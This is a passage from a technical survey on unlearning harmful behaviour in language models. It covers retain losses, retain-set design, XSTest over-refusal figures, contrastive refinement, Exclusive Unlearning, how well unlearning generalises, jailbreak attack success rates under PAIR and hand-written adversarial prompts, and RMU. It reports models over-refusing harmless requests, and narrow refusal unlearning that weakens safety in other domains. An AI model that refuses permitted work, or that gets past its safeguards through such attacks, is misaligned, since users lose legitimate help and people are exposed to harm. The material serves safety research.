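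The cross-entropy gradient raises the recorded token's score from the first step. The KL gradient changes each token's score in proportion to $p_{\text{ref}}(v) - p_\theta(v)$, so it has no effect until the model drifts from the reference, and its effect grows with the drift. If the reference model wrote the retain answers, the two losses move the scores in the same direction on average, because 70% of the recorded answers would start with "Every". If the answers came from another source, cross-entropy also teaches the model that source's style.

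Most of the evidence favours KL. Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy on normal data didn't preserve ordinary answers well and that matching the original model's predictions worked best. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) also notes that KL often works better in experiments. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* paired NPO with three retain terms and used gradients to estimate how well each one protected ordinary behaviour. Cross-entropy helped and KL helped more, while a loss on the model's internal representations was unstable. KL is a sensible default, though it requires the reference model's predictions for every retain example. Cross-entropy is still common. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) applies it to every token of a retain example, including the prompt, to keep training stable, but applies the forgetting loss only to the response.

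The direction of the divergence matters most when an answer has almost disappeared. As the probability of "Twice" approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL levels off at $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.357$. This is because forward KL weights each token by the original model's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the new model's, so a lost token adds almost nothing. Yao and colleagues chose forward KL so that the new model would still give probability to everything the original might write. *Unlearning What Matters* also uses forward KL, but *CALIBURN* and *SEPS* (2025) write the loss in the reverse direction. Anyone copying a retain loss from a paper should therefore check which model comes first in the divergence.

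### Choosing the retain set

The retain set should have the same format as the forget set. If the harmful examples are questions and answers but the retain examples are passages from books, the model can reduce both losses by treating every question as harmful. Yao and colleagues observed this shortcut, so they paired harmful questions with ordinary ones and a Harry Potter novel with other books.

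A matching format still leaves the model other shortcuts, such as reacting to a topic or a single word. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the retain set defines what the model forgets, because the forget examples alone don't show where forgetting should end. One of their tasks was to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger disaster. When they first trained it on an older dataset, using gradient ascent with a retain loss, its accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on general knowledge, from 70% to 42% on unrelated questions that shared words with the forget set, and from 36% to 6% on questions of similar form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. With most unlearning methods, the model trained on this dataset even failed a spelling question about the word "Challenger".

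Their own dataset, SUITE, includes retain questions of all these kinds, along with facts at 16 distances from the topic. A model trained on SUITE with the same method answered 45% of all the retain questions correctly, up from 24% without SUITE. The original model answered 51%. The gain may also come partly from SUITE's more varied forget questions. With NPO, the model forgot much more when trained on SUITE but retained no more.

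Other studies also find that unlearning does the most damage to examples close to the forget set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports that it most affects questions with syntax similar to the forgotten ones, so forgetting one person's date of birth can damage answers about anyone's. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that answers changed more for examples whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of the forget set, and its method samples those examples more often.

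The size of the retain set seems to matter less. *RA²* (2026) cut a retain set of encyclopedia passages from 500 to 25 and repeated the remaining passages to keep the amount of training the same. The score on a general knowledge test was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25. With set sizes in between, it ranged from 52.9% to 55.9% with no steady trend.

For a forget set of insults, the retain set could contain these kinds of examples:

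| Kind of example | Invented prompt | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | "How often should I wash my hair?" | General answers |
| Same form | "What are some compliments for someone with curly hair?" | Requests that share the phrasing |
| Same words | "Why did 'villain' become an insult?" | Harmless uses of a sensitive word |
| Same context | A recipe request to a chatbot that is playing a rude chef | Harmless uses of whatever sets off the behaviour |
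| Correct refusal | A request for help with a burglary, with the model's existing refusal | Good safety behaviour the model already has |

The fourth kind would have helped Tang and Khanna's distilled models, which stopped obeying system prompts. The fifth matters for models that already have safety training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a retain set that included ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that look harmful. For Llama 3, which already refused many harmful requests, they added examples of refusals, which made the model refuse harmful requests more reliably.

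### Measuring over-refusal with XSTest

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also make a good test. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in asking where to buy a can of coke. Others use a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport, or set violence in a video game. A model that answers everything would pass this test, so *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing a few words of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

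Röttger and colleagues read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers responses that object to a question and then answer it.

| Model, 2023 | Safe prompts: full / partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full / partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 2.5% |
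| Mistral 7B | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% / 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% / 2% |

These models are long out of date, but their errors are still informative. With its system prompt, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty, even though it identified the question as being about a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such errors to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to a word like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in harmful prompts during safety training. A forget set has the same bias unless the retain set corrects it.

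Many later studies replace the human readers with a program that searches for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". With this method, GPT-4's measured refusal rate is 13.2% instead of 8.4%, partly because the program counts "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. The error is worse with unlearned models, because the program would count blank or nonsensical replies as compliance, so developers should count those replies separately.

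XSTest is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Its prompts are single English questions, so a good score is little evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations. A developer who puts XSTest prompts in the retain set, as Zou and colleagues did, needs a different test.

### Why refusals spread, and contrastive refinement

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal by how training on one prompt affects another. Suppose a gradient step of size $\eta$ makes a refusal $y$ more likely after a harmful prompt $x$. Its effect after another prompt $x'$ is approximately

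$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')^\top \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the model learns to refuse both prompts. Lu and colleagues measured a related quantity and found that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes were very similar, and that ordinary safety training barely changed this similarity. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on look-alikes rose above 20%.

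The same calculation applies to gradient ascent, with the sign reversed. Making the opening of a helpful answer less likely after "How do I kill a person?" also makes it less likely after "How do I kill a Python process?"

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, comes before ordinary safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe XSTest prompts, without any responses. A loss at a middle layer pulls the model's internal representations of prompts of the same kind together and pushes those of different kinds apart, most strongly for pairs that the model confuses. The later layers stay frozen during this step.

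Lu and colleagues compared this with standard safety training and with a version that added the XSTest prompts to the training data. In the table, OR-Bench and PHTest are sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and were not in the training data. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose a model's ordinary answers over those of the standard version.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Harmful prompts handled safely | Answers preferred |
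|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Standard | 72% | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| | Look-alikes added | 69% | 75% | 77% | 50.1% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 83% | 86% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 34% | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| | Look-alikes added | 53% | 83% | 95% | 49.9% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 71% | 91% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 59% | 85% | 93% | 50% |
| | Look-alikes added | 59% | 85% | 91% | 49.7% |
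| | Contrastive refinement | 85% | 90% | 91% | 46% |

Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal on all three models with little or no loss of safety. It also made ordinary answers slightly worse on the two larger models and caused some loss of knowledge. Llama's score on one science test, for example, fell from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues tried the method only before refusal training, so its effect before training with a forgetting loss is unknown.

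Simply adding look-alikes helped much less, but this is weak evidence against putting them in the retain set. The 250 examples may have been too few among 21,000 to have much effect, and they may not have matched the words that caused the refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses GPT-4o to extract the cues that a model has linked with refusing. The model refused harmless prompts more often when they were closer in meaning to these cues, and training on harmless examples that matched the cues substantially reduced over-refusal while preserving resistance to attacks. A developer can similarly find the look-alikes that the model wrongly refuses and add more of that kind, with helpful answers. NVIDIA's pairs against needless refusal serve the same purpose.

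Researchers have also tried to correct over-refusal after safety training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts methods that act during training, such as contrastive refinement, with targeted interventions such as SCANS, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it answers. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model answered more of OR-Bench with SCANS than with contrastive refinement (87%), but the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell to 65%.

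### Setting and scheduling the weights

A rough calculation shows what the retain weight can do. Suppose forgetting pushes the model in one direction with constant strength $a$, and let $\delta$ be how far the model has moved. Close to the starting point, the KL loss grows with the square of the distance, as $b\delta^2/2$, where $b$ measures how strongly the retain examples react to movement in that direction. The total loss is then about

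$$-a\delta + \frac{\lambda b}{2}\delta^2$$

which is lowest at $\delta = a/(\lambda b)$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the movement and cuts the retain loss to a quarter. But if no retain example reacts to the movement, $b$ is zero and no weight can limit it. A heavier retain term therefore can't compensate for a retain set without look-alikes.

The right weight varies with the model and the loss, as Yao and colleagues' settings show, so developers have to search for it. Some also change it during training. *Response Letter*, the student project, raises the forgetting weight from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1 over three stages of training and keeps the retain weight at 1. On OPT-1.3B, ordinary answers scored −5.34 for quality with this schedule and −5.85 without it, compared with −4.76 for the original model. The harmful rate on unseen prompts was 3.3% with the schedule and 3.9% without it, but a test of about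 100 prompts is too small to detect that difference.

Zou and colleagues use the opposite schedule. Over $T$ steps, their forgetting weight falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$ while the retain weight rises from zero to $\alpha/2$. Starting with no retain weight is less risky here because their retain loss, like the KL loss, compares the model with the original and so starts at zero anyway. The gentle start makes more sense with gradient ascent, which can damage the model within a few steps. Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, adjusts the balance automatically during training. On the Challenger task, it removed all the target facts and answered 50.5% of the retain questions correctly, almost the same as the original model.

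### Reading the curves and deciding when to stop

Plotting both losses during training reveals some faults but not all of them:

| Fault | Log-probability of the harmful responses | Retain loss (KL) | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much forgetting | Falls quickly and keeps falling | Keeps rising | Ordinary answers become repetitive or blank |
| Too much retention | Hardly changes | Stays close to zero | Harmful answers continue |
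| Retain set too narrow | Falls, then levels off | Low and steady | Ordinary answers are fine, but look-alikes draw refusals or nonsense |

The third fault is easy to miss because both curves look normal. With cross-entropy, the developer should also watch for a retain loss well below its starting value, which means the model is learning the retain answers instead of keeping its original ones.

The harmful rate alone is also a poor guide to when to stop, because it can keep falling after ordinary replies have started to get worse. In the student project, the harmful rate of OPT-1.3B fell from 49.5% to 20% after 200 steps, 7.6% after 1,000 and 3.9% after 2,000. By step 1,000, the model already gave a blank reply when asked about its favourite TV show.

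A better approach is to set limits before training, for example a harmful rate below 5% and a rise in over-refusal of no more than two percentage points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together. During training, the developer saves the model every 50 or 100 steps, tests each copy on new harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and look-alikes, and keeps the first copy that meets every limit. If none does, changing the weights or the retain set will probably help more than further training.

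### Exclusive Unlearning: keep one domain and forget the rest

No forget set can list every harmful request, so *Exclusive Unlearning* (April 2026) specifies only what to keep, such as medical or mathematical skills, and makes the model forget everything else.

The model first writes its own forget set of 40,000 short exchanges, inventing both the user's message and the reply. A high sampling temperature makes the texts varied. With $N$ for the examples to keep, the loss is

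$$L = \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim N}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on forgetting. The first term pushes the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution and reaches its minimum when they are uniform, whereas gradient ascent on a fixed list has no such minimum. The second term is cross-entropy on the chosen domain. A program replaces the resulting gibberish with a fixed refusal, as in the paper's tests of gradient ascent.

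The researchers tested the method and gradient ascent on the same four models. The table shows how well medical skills were kept. "Medical training" means training on the medical data without unlearning, and the attacks are disguised harmful questions.

| Model | Medical test: original | Medical training | Exclusive Unlearning | Attack success: original | Medical training | Exclusive Unlearning |
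|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.7% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% | 45.0% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.9% | 35.7% | 35.4% | 14.2% | 39.2% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50.6% | 48.0% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 45.9% | 0.3% |

The paper gives a second figure, 47.7%, for the original Llama 3.2 3B, so that model may have lost some medical skill. GPT-5 rated the written medical answers about as highly as those of models with medical training alone. The results were similar when the skill to be kept was mathematics instead of medicine.

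Exclusive Unlearning defends against disguised questions far better than ordinary unlearning does. The researchers' explanation is that a disguise makes a harmful prompt look more like a general request, which moves it outside the region that ordinary unlearning affects. Exclusive Unlearning makes the model forget general requests too, so the disguise doesn't help.

That protection removes most of the model's other abilities. When OLMo 2 7B kept only medicine, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its general knowledge score fell from 44% to 23%, about the level of guessing. The boundary is also imprecise. The medical models still answered some requests related to care, such as how to comfort a friend whose dog had died. They may therefore also answer harmful questions close to the medical data they keep, such as how to sedate someone without their knowledge,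 and the general attack tests may not detect this.

The results also depend on how the model generates its forget set. Shortening the invented user messages from 64 tokens to 16 raised the success rate of disguised attacks on the smallest model from almost zero to between 33% and 40%. Generating the set at a lower temperature let 17% to 31% of plain harmful questions succeed. The balance between the two losses mattered less, though OLMo 2 1B needed a forgetting weight of 0.95 to reach the lowest attack success rates.

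Further training undoes much of the protection. After the researchers trained one of these models on 400 ordinary instructions, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them, and recommend it only for specialised models that nobody will train again. A hospital could meet that condition by running a medical assistant on its own servers, but a developer who publishes the weights can't stop others from training the model.

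## How far the effect spreads beyond the training examples

No forget set covers every harmful response, so unlearning is useful only if it also removes harmful responses outside the set. Yao and colleagues' models did well on unseen harmful prompts, but mostly by giving blank or meaningless replies. A better test is whether the effect spreads in a model that still answers in sentences.

### A test with 100 corrected triples

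Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. (Their first author is not the Zhang who introduced NPO.) They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and split them at random into 100 for training and 100 for testing. An uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful response to each training request, and GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons. The researchers checked every response by hand. Their retain set was 1,000 ordinary conversations. The training data contained no adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's refusals.

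The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two models that already follow instructions, in six ways:

- Training on refusals alone makes GPT-4o's refusals more likely and ignores the harmful responses.
- DPO favours the refusal over the harmful response. The researchers tried a large and a small $\beta$.
- RMU and Circuit Breaker change the model's internal representations of the harmful responses.
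- The combined loss uses NPO on the harmful responses and ordinary training on the refusals.

Each method also included a retain loss. The untreated comparison models were trained only on the retain set, which may have slightly weakened their existing safety training.

The table shows how often the model responds harmfully to the 100 unseen requests when they are asked plainly, with ten hand-written adversarial prompts, and under PAIR, an automated attack. The last column shows over-refusal on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

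| Model | Training | Plain requests | Hand-written adversarial prompts | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retain set only | 25% | 67.8% | 80% | 4.0% |
| | Refusals alone | 17% | 54.3% | 69% | 4.4% |
| | DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 48% | 8.8% |
| | DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 35.6% |
| | RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 11.6% |
| | Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 7% | 5.2% |
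| | Combined loss | 0% | 0.8% | 15% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Retain set only | 67% | 74.2% | 73% | 2.8% |
| | Refusals alone | 34% | 27.3% | 65% | 5.6% |
| | DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 7.7% | 41% | 17.6% |
| | DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.4% | 25% | 24.4% |
| | RMU | 2% | 14.6% | 52% | 2.0% |
| | Circuit Breaker | 0% | 7.4% | 19% | 10.0% |
| | Combined loss | 1% | 1.7% | 26% | 7.2% |

The combined loss reduced Llama's harmful rate under hand-written adversarial prompts from 67.8% to 0.8%, while training on refusals alone reduced it only to 54.3%. The combined loss worked almost as well on unseen requests as on the training requests, where the harmful rates were 0.1% for Llama and 1.5% for Mistral. The researchers repeated the experiment on three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The combined loss reduced their harmful rates from between 43% and 46% to below 1%, compared with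 23% to 40% after training on refusals alone.

This protection made Llama much more likely to refuse harmless requests. After training with the combined loss, it refused 74 of the 250 XSTest prompts, up from 10. DPO with a small $\beta$ caused even more over-refusal. Circuit Breaker had the best balance on Llama, but it often answered adversarial prompts with nonsense, whereas the combined loss usually gave a readable refusal. Including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the retain set would probably have limited the over-refusal.

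The two versions of DPO differ because a large $\beta$ makes the training pressure against harmful responses weaken sooner. Llama's perplexity on harmful responses to the unseen requests rose from 1.7 to 855,000 with the small $\beta$ but only to 2.2 with the large one, which left those responses about as predictable as before. Training on refusals alone left the perplexity at 1.7. In general, the methods that made harmful responses very unlikely also resisted the attacks best.

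Both additions to NPO were necessary. Without the refusals, the models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Without the retain loss, Llama's score on a conversation test fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of this damage did not show up on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where its score fell by only about one percentage point.

The results show that unlearning spreads to new requests, but not that it spreads to kinds of harm missing from the forget set. The requests were split at random, so similar harms appeared in both the training and test halves. For example, the training half included a request about buying a handgun illegally, and the test half included one about smuggling a bomb through an airport. This split doesn't test whether a model can forget bomb-making by unlearning theft, as the paper's title suggests. A developer can test this by leaving an entire category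 out of training. The automated judge was only about 94.5% accurate in its makers' own tests, so differences of a few points between the best methods mean little.

### Similar answers to different questions

Zhang and colleagues explain the spread by similarities among harmful responses, which share phrases, steps and internal representations.

The shared phrases include openings such as "Here's a plan". After unlearning, Llama almost never used such an opening for an unseen harmful request, but it still used them in other contexts. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of starting with "Here" only fell from 93.4% to 92.8%.

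Some practical steps, such as using false identity papers, appear in answers about many different crimes. But unlearning also affected words specific to the unseen requests. At one point in an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 51% to 0.004%.

The researchers plotted the model's last-layer states in two dimensions. Harmful responses formed one cluster and harmless responses another. Plain harmful requests also clustered together, but adversarial versions of the same requests fell outside that cluster. This could explain why training on refusals alone worked better on plain requests than on adversarial ones. The model may have learned to recognise a type of question, which an adversarial prompt changes. The harmful answer stays much the same, so a loss on the answer still applies.

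This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers didn't vary the similarity between training and test responses to see whether the spread changed. They also didn't run a relearning test, so a low probability doesn't show that the model lost the knowledge. Llama's over-refusal suggests that some of the spread is just greater caution, but caution can't explain all of it, because Circuit Breaker protected Llama almost as well with little over-refusal.

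### A mechanism shared across harm types

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different harms share something inside the model. They looked for parameters that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary ones, then set them to zero. These were 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

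To test for spread, they chose the parameters using one category of harm and measured the effect on another. They removed training prompts that belonged to both categories, which kept the training and test harms separate in a way that the random split of HarmBench does not. For example, when they tested whether removing malware parameters affected privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

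Removing the parameters for any one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For example, removing those for malware also reduced hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The parameter sets for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with the parameters for trivia questions. The models couldn't refuse in these tests, so the reduction reflects a weaker ability to write harmful answers.

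Orgad and colleagues show that harmful answers depend on these parameters, but not that the parameters are the whole mechanism. When they kept only these parameters and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working. The finding also concerns producing harmful text rather than knowing about harm, since the altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Brief training on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers.

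The shared mechanism seems to depend partly on earlier safety training. The researchers compared how much they could reduce harmfulness before accuracy on a trivia test fell by more than five percentage points. The reduction was 92.2% for the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 47.5% for the version that was only pre-trained. Unlearning may therefore spread less in a model without safety training, but the study didn't train with a forgetting loss.

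Shared parameters explain the spread less well for Mistral 7B, which Orgad and colleagues describe as trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety. When they prevented it from refusing, removing parameters reduced its harmfulness by at most 39.7% if trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by no more than ten points, compared with 97% for Llama. Yet the effect of training with the combined loss had spread to unseen requests about as well on the same Mistral model as on Llama. The shared parameters are therefore probably not the only reason for the spread. Refusals may account for more of it on Mistral, since the combined loss trains the model to refuse.

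Harms that share a mechanism may still need different losses. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried a loss designed for dangerous knowledge on toxic text, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while a loss designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%. This result and that of Orgad and colleagues can both be correct, because Atil, Gupta and Passonneau measured how often a model continues a text offensively, while Orgad and colleagues measured how well it carries out harmful requests.

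### Where the spread fails

Unlearning spreads poorly to harms with no fixed content. Instructions for building a bomb tend to contain the same materials and steps, but a persuasive article can use many different arguments. When PAIR succeeded against the unlearned models, the request was often open-ended, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Two articles that deny the scale of a genocide may share almost no claims, so forgetting one does little to prevent the other. Insults may have the same problem.

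Zhang and colleagues used AIR-Bench 2024, a set of harmful requests based on regulations and company policies, to look for further failures. After training Llama with the combined loss, they attacked it with 15 requests from each of 16 categories. Many of the failures involved discrimination, hate or harm to children, where the harm was often implicit. For example, a model asked to sort profiles by nationality can give a biased answer that contains no sentence a forget set would include. Because each category had only 15 requests, the results are better for identifying weaknesses than for ranking them.

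Studies of ordinary safety training have found a similar gap. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, report that safety-trained models seem unbiased when asked directly but show stronger stereotypes in word association tests. In ambiguous contexts, the early layers of these models don't represent race, which probably keeps their safeguards from activating. Strengthening the models' representation of race, the opposite of making them forget it, reduced the bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that the explicit bias of a small Llama model fell almost to zero during safety training, while its implicit bias stayed about the same. Neither result comes from a forgetting loss, but training on a forget set of openly prejudiced answers would probably leave the same gap.

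Reducing one bias can increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compared methods for removing bias along one dimension at a time and found both helpful and harmful effects on the other dimensions. Religious bias was especially closely linked to the others. A developer who unlearns one form of prejudice should test for others as well.

Training on clear-cut crimes doesn't teach a model which policy-dependent requests a particular operator allows. A chemical sprayer has legitimate uses, for example, and whether a model should write a dating script for young adults depends on the operator's rules. The developer has to add examples of both allowed and prohibited requests of this kind, with the allowed ones in the retain set.

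How far unlearning spreads to other languages depends on what the model has to unlearn. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained a small multilingual model with DPO on English pairs alone, and its probability of producing toxic continuations fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. But *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) translated the TOFU biographies into several languages and found that forgetting of these facts stayed mostly in the language used for unlearning. So a developer whose forget set is in English should test dangerous instructions in every language the product supports, even if the model no longer produces insults in any of them.

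### Damage to harmless knowledge

Unlearning can also affect harmless answers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as the legal uses of a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. After training with the combined loss, Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. Llama's high over-refusal on XSTest is consistent with this result, because XSTest prompts contain alarming words and these questions mostly don't. Llama had kept the knowledge but often refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

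Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found much more damage with other losses. They trained an earlier version of Mistral 7B to unlearn 50 harmful samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, with TruthfulQA as the retain set, and stopped when none of its answers on the forget set were harmful. They then used keywords from the harmful samples to write 161 harmless questions. A sample about mixing chemicals, for example, might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning gibberish or an incomplete answer.

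| Method | Average score | Answers scoring 1 | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 7.3 | 0% | 53.5% |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 3.5 | 38.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain loss | 2.3 | 75.2% | 51.6% |
| NPO with training on retain answers | 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.6% |

The general knowledge test detected almost none of this damage, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment without a retain loss. After NPO, its score was unchanged, even though almost a third of the answers to related questions were useless.

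Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions on unrelated subjects that the unlearned models couldn't answer. Between 82% and 89% of the answers scored 1. The search kept only questions that had already produced very poor answers, so these percentages are a poor guide to how common such failures are, but they show that the damage extends beyond the subjects in the forget set.

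The damage was hard to repair. When the researchers trained the model unlearned with Yao and colleagues' method on the questions it had failed, its answers to the related questions recovered, but the rate of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with ordinary training and to 90% with a KL loss towards the original model. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. The share of related questions with the lowest score fell to 8.1% in the first round, then rose to 65.2% in the second and fell to 27.6% in the third.

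One study found far less damage than the other, but they differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. The combined loss gave the model refusals to replace harmful answers, and its retain set contained varied conversations. The methods in the second study had no corrected responses, and their retain set covered only one kind of question. Either difference could have contributed, and both support using corrected triples with a broad retain set.

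Other methods also damage related knowledge. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for unlearning dangerous biology, using more than 350,000 questions on topics at different distances from the target. With every method, accuracy fell most on topics near the target, and with most methods it recovered as the topics became more distant. The pattern varied between methods but was nearly the same across four families of models, so a developer may learn more by comparing methods than by changing the model.

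They also found that accuracy fell much more on the original dangerous questions than on differently worded questions about the same subjects. A method can therefore damage harmless knowledge while leaving much of the dangerous knowledge in place.

Orgad and colleagues saw a different side effect when they removed the shared parameters. Llama's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two Qwen models usually answered them but often apologised first. Finance is close to subjects that safety training teaches models to refuse, such as insider trading, and general benchmarks contain few such questions.

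### When unlearning a refusal weakens others

A developer may also want a model to unlearn refusals. A medical chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that a general assistant might decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning refusals in one domain can leave other domains unaffected. They collected a model's own refusals in one domain and used NPO to make them less likely.

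The researchers tried this separately for cybersecurity and physical safety. The table shows how often Mistral 7B refused test prompts in seven domains. For bias and toxicity, an unbiased or harmless answer also counts as a refusal. For the last column, they added correct refusals from the other domains to the retain set, along with ordinary examples.

| Test domain | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, others retained |
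|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Physical safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 94% |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals mainly weakened refusals about physical safety. Unlearning safety refusals had a much wider effect, and cybersecurity refusals fell even further than safety refusals. The model also became more willing to answer questions that invited religious prejudice. Results were similar on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where cybersecurity refusals fell from 93% to 13% after safety refusals were unlearned. The effects of training on harmful answers instead of unlearning refusals also spread to other domains.

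Adding correct refusals to the retain set fully restored cybersecurity refusals on Mistral but repaired only part of the damage in bias and privacy. On Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered only to 55%. The added refusals therefore help, but they don't guarantee that the change will stay within one domain.

Mushtaq and colleagues found that overlap between domains in the original Mistral model may predict where refusals weaken. At an early layer, the model's representation of physical safety overlapped with those of all the other domains, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped most with that of physical safety. Refusals weakened in roughly the same pattern. This is weak evidence because there were only two target domains, so developers still need to measure refusals in every domain after training.

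## Unlearning by changing internal representations or weights

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. Training on a forget set can therefore also change the hidden states, or the weights that produce them, without using a loss computed on the output probabilities.

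### RMU: pushing hidden states towards a random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the WMDP test of dangerous knowledge together with a method for lowering scores on it, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works in four steps:

1. Draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keep it fixed.
2. Run harmful text through the model and read the hidden states at one early layer.
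3. Train the model to move these states towards $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the length of the target.
4. Run ordinary text through the model and the reference model, and train the model to keep its hidden states close to the reference model's.

With $h_\theta(x, i)$ for the hidden state of the $i$-th token of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{fgt}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \lVert h_\theta(x, i) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \lVert h_\theta(x, i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x, i) \rVert^2$$

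The first covers harmful text, and the second, which is weighted, covers ordinary text. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5. If $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 50, the target is (40, 30), which is ten times as long. Later layers process such long states poorly. An earlier version of the method pushed the states in a chosen direction, meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. The researchers switched to a random direction after finding that the extra length produced the effect.

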